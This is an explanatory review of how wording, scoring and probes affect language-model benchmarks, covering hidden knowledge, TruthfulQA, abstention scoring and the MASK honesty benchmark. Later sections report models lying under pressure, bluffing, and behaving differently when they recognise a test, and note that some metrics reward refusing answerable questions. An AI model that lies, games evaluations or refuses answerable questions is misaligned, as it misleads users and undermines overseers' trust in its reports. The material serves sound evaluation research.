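Gonen and colleagues found in 2023 that models did worse with prompts that had higher perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model that gives each token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10 on that text. On the older fill-in tests, Jiang and colleagues likewise tended to get their largest gains by replacing complicated or unusual sentences. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of such tests, suggests that some paraphrases work better because they resemble the training text.

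Familiarity doesn't explain every effect of wording, however. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on the science test ARC-Easy by 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. If unfamiliar wording only made an option less likely to be chosen, accuracy should have risen. The models evidently became more likely to choose the reworded options, perhaps because these were more natural English than the originals. Scores on a multiple-choice test depend on how the wording of each option compares with the others.

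### Prompt sensitivity as a distance between internal states

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) give a mathematical account of these effects. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Two prompts with the same meaning produce different states, h₀ and h₁, and Liu and Chu ask how much that difference can change the probability of an answer y.

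They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there. Let g be the gradient, a list of how fast the answer's log-probability changes with each number in h₀, and let Δh be h₁ − h₀. Then

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh,

and the size of this change can't exceed ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the states.

With only two numbers in each state, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. If Δh is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The actual change is 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, enough to make the answer 11 times as probable. If Δh is (4, −3), the limit is still 2.5 but the actual change is zero. A large distance therefore allows a large change in the answer but doesn't guarantee one.

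Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between the states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not fast enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

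The comparison with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. For the images, Liu and Chu rescaled every state to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do this for the language models, and it may partly reflect larger numbers in the later layers. A Taylor expansion is also reliable only for small distances. Some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others with the last option. An option letter is more likely to follow "Answer:" than a list of options, so even a model that understood both prompts perfectly should give the letter different probabilities. This may also explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in raw next-token scores than the question did.

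One testable prediction of the account is that edits that move the hidden state further are more likely to change the answer. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors moved the state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. That order fits the results in *Brittlebench*, where damaged text lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score far more than paraphrases did. Reordering much of a template also moved the state further than reordering a little of it. It is unclear whether reordering words matters more than replacing them, because Liu and Chu's main text and appendix contradict each other on this.

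Liu and Chu also tested whether the distance causes the sensitivity. They ran one prompt through part of a model, replaced its hidden state with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average difference in the answer's log-probability was 2.49 before the replacement, a factor of about 12. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the effect of the wording passes through these states, which is expected because the model calculates its answer from them. The experiment does not show why the states differ.

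In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that the final answer can hide. They masked different combinations of words in a question and recorded how a model's score for the correct answer changed. The interaction of two words is the score with both present, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. The interaction of "green" and "hand" in "green hand", for example, captures the meaning "beginner", which neither word has separately. The method extends to larger groups of words.

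In their examples, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed substantially between two equivalent templates even when the model's answer stayed the same. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions and in prompts with solved examples. Interactions among many words were the least stable, but arithmetic alone could produce that pattern. An interaction of four words adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if a new template shifted each score independently, the result would vary four times as much as a single score, compared with twice as much for an interaction of two words. The changes behind an unchanged answer may therefore be less dramatic than the percentages make them seem.

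### Right answers that a model almost never gives

A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

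The full definition then averages K over all wordings of the question. It applies the all-wordings rule to rankings, so a model knows a fact perfectly only if it ranks every pair correctly under every wording.

An answer's score can be external or internal. External scores use the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues got the internal score by training a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether the answer is right. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

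The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1. An LLM judge marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The answers' own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

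The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking whether an answer was true always worked better than using the answer's probability. For knowledge of English, however, Hu and Levy found that direct probabilities were usually at least as accurate as questions. Competition between surface forms may explain why the results differ, because a rare name such as "Volvo Buses" has a low probability even when the model can recognise it as correct.

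On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model did not produce it in those 1,000 attempts. The model may still produce such an answer very rarely, because an answer with a probability of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

Some of these cases may be luck. A model can keep giving the same few answers, as Gemma did in the Volvo case, where only four candidates were wrong. A probe that ranked answers at random would put a single correct answer ahead of those four a fifth of the time. The average K is safer evidence, because random ranking would pull it towards one half.

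The probe may also have learned patterns from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions of the same four kinds, and Zhong and colleagues had shown that such training can reveal a lot about manufacturers. For instance, a probe could learn that answers repeating a word from the question are usually right. Such patterns are less likely to explain the probe's advantage on questions about spouses and authors, whose names are hard to predict from the question.

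Hidden knowledge had limited practical use in this experiment. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer wherever it was missing from the choices would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the correct answer.

### Telling true from false in unfamiliar text

Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, because each extra wording would have meant generating and marking many more answers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens inside a model when the wording changes. The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten open models, using simple factual statements and question-answer pairs from MMLU, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. They then added typing errors or extra punctuation, negated the statements,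 put the words in an unusual order, or translated the text into French or Spanish.

A probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. AUC fell as perplexity rose for all three kinds of probe on all four datasets.

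Earlier studies had usually trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a failure might have meant only that the probe had learned the wrong pattern. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on text altered the same way. They therefore attribute the decline to the models rather than the probes, and argue that brittle internal knowledge probably plays a key part in unstable benchmark scores.

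On MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly in an ordinary test, the probes were better at separating true from false to begin with, but their accuracy fell at least as steeply when the text changed. A right answer to the usual wording therefore doesn't guarantee a stable internal signal. However, Haller and colleagues selected these questions by Llama's answers in the ordinary test, so the result doesn't show that Llama could still answer the altered versions. If it couldn't, its answers may have become less accurate along with the probes.

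Unfamiliarity is also only part of the explanation. Translation sharply lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither AUC nor perplexity, although *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that adding negation words to fill-in-the-blank sentences greatly lowered BERT's accuracy. Some MMLU subjects with high perplexity, such as electrical engineering, were among the most stable.

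### What a probe can prove

Gekhman and colleagues found more knowledge inside models than in their answers, and Haller and colleagues found that internal knowledge is fragile. Both findings can be true because the first study compared internal and external scores under the same wording, while the second mainly compared internal scores under different wordings. For example, a probe might rank 85% of answer pairs correctly with an ordinary question and 65% with an oddly worded one, while the model's output probabilities rank 65% and 55% correctly.

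Together, these findings count against the idea that a model stores a fixed set of facts and that wording affects only whether it expresses them. They also suggest that Gekhman and colleagues' figures would be lower if they averaged K over many wordings, as their definition requires. The models they tested might still have hidden knowledge, because the external scores would probably fall too. Repeating the experiment with several wordings per question would show whether the gap between internal and external scores widens or narrows.

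A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information from the model's activity with the help of labelled examples. To find out how much the examples contributed, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did with prompts, or test the probe on kinds of fact that were not in its training examples. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe can reject a wrong answer because it detects the model's uncertainty, so a rejection doesn't show that the model has the right answer. Ranking all the candidate answers to one question is a stricter test than judging statements one at a time.

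When a probe fails, the model may still hold the information. Haller and colleagues' internal probes read only the hidden state of a statement's last token. If a statement is translated or full of typing errors, the model might spread the information over other tokens, or store it in a form that takes more training examples to decode. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters declined most steeply under one of the internal probes, but larger Llama models were slightly more stable when the researchers used the probability of "True". At least some of the fragility may therefore come from the probe.

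Even a very accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it answers. To test that, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Replacing a whole hidden state, as Liu and Chu did, changes too much at once to show which part mattered. A better test would change only the pattern that the probe reads.

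## What this means for tests of honesty

A statement is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes, so someone who sincerely repeats an outdated figure is honest but not truthful. Researchers can test a model's truthfulness with only an answer key, but to test its honesty they also need to find out what it believes.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statement with its belief, and its belief with the truth. If the belief is false, the model is inaccurate. If the statement differs from the belief, and the model intends someone to accept the statement as true, the model is lying. A model with a false belief can therefore lie and happen to state the truth.

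Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives consistently when the prompt doesn't pressure it to say something false. Measuring honesty under this definition therefore requires measuring what the model knows, and that measurement is sensitive to wording and scoring.

A single false answer could come from ignorance, failed elicitation or dishonesty. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. A model that writes "1936" may never have learned the date. It may give the right year when asked directly but the wrong one in the middle of a long essay, which is a failure of elicitation. Or it may give the right year when asked directly but write "1936" when told to sell a fake opening-day ticket with that date on it, which is dishonesty. In the last two cases, the model is right under one prompt and wrong under another.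 To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the incentive to lie and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provided "accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

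### TruthfulQA under different prompts

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, shows how much a prompt can change a truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" gets a full truthfulness score even if the model could have given the right answer. They record separately whether an answer is informative.

TruthfulQA tested the largest GPT-3 model on its full set of questions under six prompts. The default prompt contained six ordinary trivia questions with answers. The helpful prompt put an instruction before the same six examples, telling an imaginary professor to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt gave three example answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. Of the other three prompts, one presented the question alone, one put it in an online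 chat and one put it in a blog post. The people who marked the answers did not know which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | All true answers | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 2.2% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Question alone | 23.4% | 5.5% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Blog post | 24.0% | 11.7% | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Online chat | 23.3% | 24.2% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
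| Helpful | 21.4% | 36.7% | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Harmful | 10.9% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The helpful prompt raised the share of true answers by 37.7 points over the default, but 34.5 of those points came from uninformative answers. The remaining 3.2 points could be due to chance. The instruction made GPT-3 assert fewer falsehoods, but it brought out little or no extra knowledge.

The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions exaggerates some of the differences. They produced 437 of the questions by writing drafts and discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with the default prompt, which lowered that prompt's score. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with the default prompt, 0.32 with the question alone and 0.60 with the helpful prompt. The question alone therefore beat the default prompt by about half as much as on the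 full set, but the helpful prompt kept most of its advantage.

These scores are little evidence of how honest a model is. GPT-3 was a base model, so after a prompt containing three answers from a conspiracy theorist, its most likely continuation was another such answer. Nobody measured which answers it would give consistently, so there was no established belief to compare with its statements. Rewording the questions, however, hardly changed the scores. For example, GPT-3 said that a goldfish has a three-second memory in response to two different wordings. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a misconception this stable could count as a belief, and a model that repeated it would be honest.

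In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA. Later models do much better on the benchmark, and Ren and colleagues report that scores now rise with model size. They take this as a sign that TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy.

### When guessing pays

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that ordinary marking always favours the guess. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mark answers only as right or wrong.

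They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise say "I don't know".

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so the model should decline. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equally good. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

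Stating the threshold matters because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the prompt omits the threshold, one model may answer more cautiously than another that has learned the same facts, only because the two respond as if the penalty were different.

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist in finished models largely because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Their calculation proves that guessing gets the best score on such tests, but not that training has taught models to guess. Training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a penalty for errors and one without, could settle the matter.

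Models do not always admit ignorance when asked to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The inconsistent answers suggest that the model did not know the date. Under Ren and colleagues' definition it was not lying, because it had no stable belief to contradict, but it was still bluffing. A test that measures only lying would miss this.

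### Scoring "I don't know"

SimpleQA reveals bluffing because it counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. Wei and colleagues say the ideal model gets as many questions right as possible and skips those it is not confident about. To rank models by a single number, however, an evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

One common summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For n questions, with c correct answers and i incorrect ones,

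F1 = 2c / (n + c + i).

An extra answer with probability p of being right adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.6%, the best result at the time on their corrected set of 1,000 questions. A model with that score can expect to gain from any guess more than 28% likely to be right.

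Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, make errors more expensive. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its main score is

100 × (c − i) / n.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A partly correct answer and "I don't know" both score zero. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, i/(n − c), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

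The next table applies these rules to a hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would get four of the other 40 right by guessing.

| What the model does | Accuracy | F1 | AA-Omniscience score | Score with a penalty of 3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 60, declines 40 | 60% | 75% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Answers 60, guesses 40 | 64% | 64% | 28 | −44 | 100% |
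| Declines all 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Of these measures, only accuracy favours guessing here. The hallucination rate favours refusing instead, because a model can get a perfect rate by refusing every question. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that refused every question would also have placed fourth among the 36 models in the original study, since only three scored above zero.

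In that study, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. A test that counted only right answers would have rated them equal. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% of the questions but gave wrong answers to only about 22%, so its main score was higher than GPT-5's.

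In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this version at its highest reasoning setting, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures means that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, must therefore be about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

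Combining the measures can reward a model for refusing a question it could answer correctly. In the company's overall index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and refuses nine. If it answered one of those nine correctly, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57.1%) to 12/20 (60.0%), which would subtract 0.14 points, so its index score would fall by about 0.04 points overall.

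The benchmark's prompt instructs every model to say when it doesn't know the answer, because that is better than answering wrongly. In the original study, one model attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%. Since all the models received the same instruction, these results can't show how much it changed their behaviour. Lin and colleagues' comparison of the default and helpful prompts does show how much the prompt changed GPT-3's behaviour.

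An evaluator could test a current model by asking it the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that took the thresholds into account would attempt fewer questions as the threshold rose, and at least 90% of its answers should be right at the 90% threshold. If the model attempted the same questions each time, the instruction would have had no effect.

Refusing to answer isn't always honest either. A model that says "I don't know" when it does know is truthful by Lin and colleagues' standard, but its statement about itself is false. Marking can also hide honest uncertainty. In an example from Jackson and colleagues' instructions to the LLM judge, a model is asked who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the judge must mark the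 reply as not attempted.

### Confidence depends on the format too

A threshold helps only if a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true.

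However, calibration became worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above". A change of format can therefore alter a model's decision to answer even when its knowledge stays the same. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will give them when the threshold is 75%. Its expected score on each is 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, whereas declining would score zero. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might blame recklessness when the cause was poor calibration.

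### How MASK measures lying

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tries to separate lying from ignorance by asking about the same fact with and without pressure. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of which its designers keep private to check whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

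The model first receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false without telling it to lie. In the poverty example, the prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who claims to have almost eliminated poverty. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, it also gets two indirect questions about related details.

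An LLM judge then works out which answer to the proposition each reply implies, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers agree but the answer under pressure contradicts them, the program counts a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or the model says it doesn't know, the program records "no belief" rather than a lie. It records evasion separately, so a reply that only mentions what "some people say" doesn't count as a lie. In one of the six types of scenario, the system message supplies the relevant facts, so there are no neutral questions.

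Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models and report results for a few more. The table shows six of them. The fifth column gives lies as a share of all cases except evasions and those without a belief. The last column shows how often each model's neutral answers were correct.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
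| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Knowing the facts evidently didn't stop these models from stating falsehoods. GPT-4o was right on 78.6% of the neutral questions but contradicted its neutral answers in 44.5% of the examples. Its lies were concentrated on particular examples. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples. If its chance of lying had been 44.5% on every run of every example, that figure would have been above 99%.

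A model can have a low lying rate because it knows little. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with little knowledge, has the lowest lying rate in the full results, half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it both committed to an answer and had a belief in only 27% of the examples, and it lied in about half of those.

This also affects the claim that larger models lie more. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between training computation and the honesty score, which is 100% minus the lying rate. The correlation between training computation and accuracy was 0.87. The link between size and lying weakened when they left out the examples on which a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also required honesty in all ten runs. The evidence that more training computation doesn't make models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less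 honest.

Ren and colleagues also tried to make models more honest. A system message asking for honest and truthful replies raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Training that shifted the models' hidden states towards those produced by honest prompts raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. An evasive reply improves this score as much as an honest one, so some of the gain may come from evasive replies like GPT-3's "I have no comment" on TruthfulQA.

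Later work has adopted the MASK benchmark and its main conclusion. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as showing that even state-of-the-art models "readily lie under pressure". How often models lie depends on what counts as a belief.

### One set of answers, two lying rates

Suppose a model gives false answers to 60 of 100 questions under pressure. An evaluator with a loose rule asks each question once in neutral terms and treats the reply as the model's belief. This evaluator finds that 50 of the 60 false answers contradict the model's beliefs, so the lying rate is 50% of all questions. An evaluator with a strict rule asks each question in five different wordings and accepts a belief only if all five replies agree. This evaluator finds that 30 of the false answers contradict the model's beliefs, so the lying rate is 30%, even though the model's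 answers under pressure are the same.

The two evaluators disagree about 20 questions. On these, the model's answer to the pressure prompt contradicted its answer to one neutral wording, but it hadn't given that neutral answer to all five neutral wordings. The model may have lied about facts it knew imperfectly, or it may have known them so poorly that the pressure prompt changed its answer just as any other new wording might have.

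The strict rule isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose the model lied on all 50 questions and gives the right answer to any neutral wording 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will be right on all five wordings for 0.9⁵ × 50, or about 30, questions, so the strict rule would miss about 20 lies. The same figures would appear if the model had lied on only 30 questions and the other 20 were failures of elicitation.

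Dividing by the number of questions on which the model has a belief can even reverse the comparison. If the loose rule finds a belief on 90 of the 100 questions and the strict rule on 50, the lying rate is 50/90 (56%) under the loose rule and 30/50 (60%) under the strict rule. An evaluator should therefore report how many questions passed the belief rule along with the lying rate.

MASK's rule lies between the two in this example. Asking the same neutral question three times tests whether random sampling changes the answer, but not whether the wording does. A model with a slight preference for one answer could give it all three times and still give another when the wording changed. The two indirect questions are a better check, but MASK has them only for yes-or-no propositions. They also help filter out guesses. If a model answered yes-or-no questions at random, its three direct answers would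 agree a quarter of the time, but all five would agree only one time in 16.

### Do the safeguards suffice?

Besides repeating questions, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that mention new evidence, because these might change what a model believes instead of tempting it to lie. They also excluded matters of opinion and obviously fictional scenarios. People wrote the pressure prompts, and the lead authors reviewed nearly every example.

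To check the LLM judge, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and the results matched the judge's on 86.4% of them, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 92%. If all the disagreements went in the same direction, a lying rate could be wrong by almost 14 points. That would not close the gap between Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it could easily change the order of models with similar scores. The check also tests only whether the judge classified the replies correctly, not whether a consistent reply to a neutral question is a belief.

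As another check on MASK's labels, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply under pressure and asked it whether it had told the truth. Its response matched the label in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as a lie. About 67% of those cases were lies, so a model that always said it had lied would have matched about 67% of the labels. GPT-4o's agreement was about halfway between that baseline and perfect agreement. This supports the labels, but the follow-up question was also asked without pressure. The check confirms that GPT-4o gives a different answer outside the role, but it doesn't show whether the model had that answer available when it wrote the false one.

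The definition of lying also requires an intention to mislead, which MASK does not measure. Its designers built the intention into the scenarios by choosing situations in which the text could plausibly deceive someone. A model that writes a misleading press statement may be treating the task as role-play. The statement could do the same harm as an intentional lie, but the remedy might be different.

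The most serious gap is the lack of a control for the prompt itself. A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to lie, but it also differs from a neutral question in its length, its task and the role it assigns. These differences can change an answer even without pressure. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for the same facts in short questions and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone, but get it wrong when writing about his life. They found systematic mismatches of this kind across 600 queries. Accuracy also depended on where a fact came in the request, and one wrong answer made another more likely.

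An evaluator could control for this by writing a second version of each pressure prompt, with the same role, task and length but no reason to lie. In the poverty example, the official could want to draw attention to poverty. If a model contradicted its belief on 45 of 100 questions with the original prompts and on 8 with the matched ones, about 37 percentage points of the lying rate would be due to the incentive. Without matched prompts, MASK's figures give the combined effect of pressure and everything else that changed.

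Failed elicitation is still unlikely to explain most of the lies MASK recorded. Many of the facts are widely documented, and the models answered neutral questions about them consistently. GPT-4o repeated its false answers on the same examples. Ren and colleagues found that models that preferred honest outcomes in a separate set of choices tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −0.5. MASK therefore gives good evidence that these models said things under pressure that they would otherwise contradict, but its exact percentages depend on the belief rule and the prompts.

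Evidence could also come from inside the model. If a truth probe marked a statement as false while the model was writing it, that would be evidence that the model wasn't simply ignorant, although a probe's accuracy can also fall when the wording changes.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of honesty can also fail because the model responds to being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" because these might reveal that a scenario was artificial and that no one would be deceived. More recent models are better at detecting such signs. Some have written in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and researchers have found that models can behave differently when they recognise one.

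A model that recognises a prompt as a test might lie less because it treats the prompt as a test of honesty, or lie more because it treats the scenario as an exercise without victims. Suppose a model recognises 40% of the pressure prompts as tests and lies on 10% of those, but lies on 50% of the prompts it doesn't recognise. The measured lying rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, although the rate in situations that don't look like tests is 50%.

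An evaluator can't correct for this just by discarding the prompts that a model calls a test. The model may recognise other tests without saying so, and the ones it mentions may be the crudest, which are also the easiest to refuse. It is better to write two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic details, and compare how often the model lies in each. If the rates differ, the artificial version is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. Even if the rates are the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

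## Audits of published benchmarks and ways to report scores

Benchmark designers can prevent some of these problems, and anyone who publishes a score can make the rest easier to see. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, looking for evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

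A test can give steady scores and still lack construct validity. A model that finds the right option by picking the odd one out may get the same score on every run, but that score is poor evidence that it knows the subject. Prompt sensitivity is a related problem, because if a model loses 20 points when a question mark replaces a line break, the test measures how well it handles formatting as well as what it knows.

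Researchers can check validity by comparing scores across tests. Scores on a test of factual knowledge should correlate with scores on other knowledge tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of something else, such as following formatting instructions (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, a method Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks one question at a time.

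### What the review counted

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts to leave 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those papers and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

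Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Exact matching was the only scoring method in 40.7% of them, and it can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The review did not count how many benchmarks tested robustness to prompts, because its list of questions did not include one about it. Some of the figures it does report are uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed on whether a paper defined what it measured only 54% of the time, when tossing coins would have produced 50% agreement. The finding that 78.2% of papers gave a definition is therefore unreliable. Bean and colleagues report no agreement rate for the question about statistics.

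The review also covers only papers that introduced benchmarks at academic conferences. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now mostly establish what their models can do through press releases and blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. Reporting in those posts and releases could be better or worse than in the papers.

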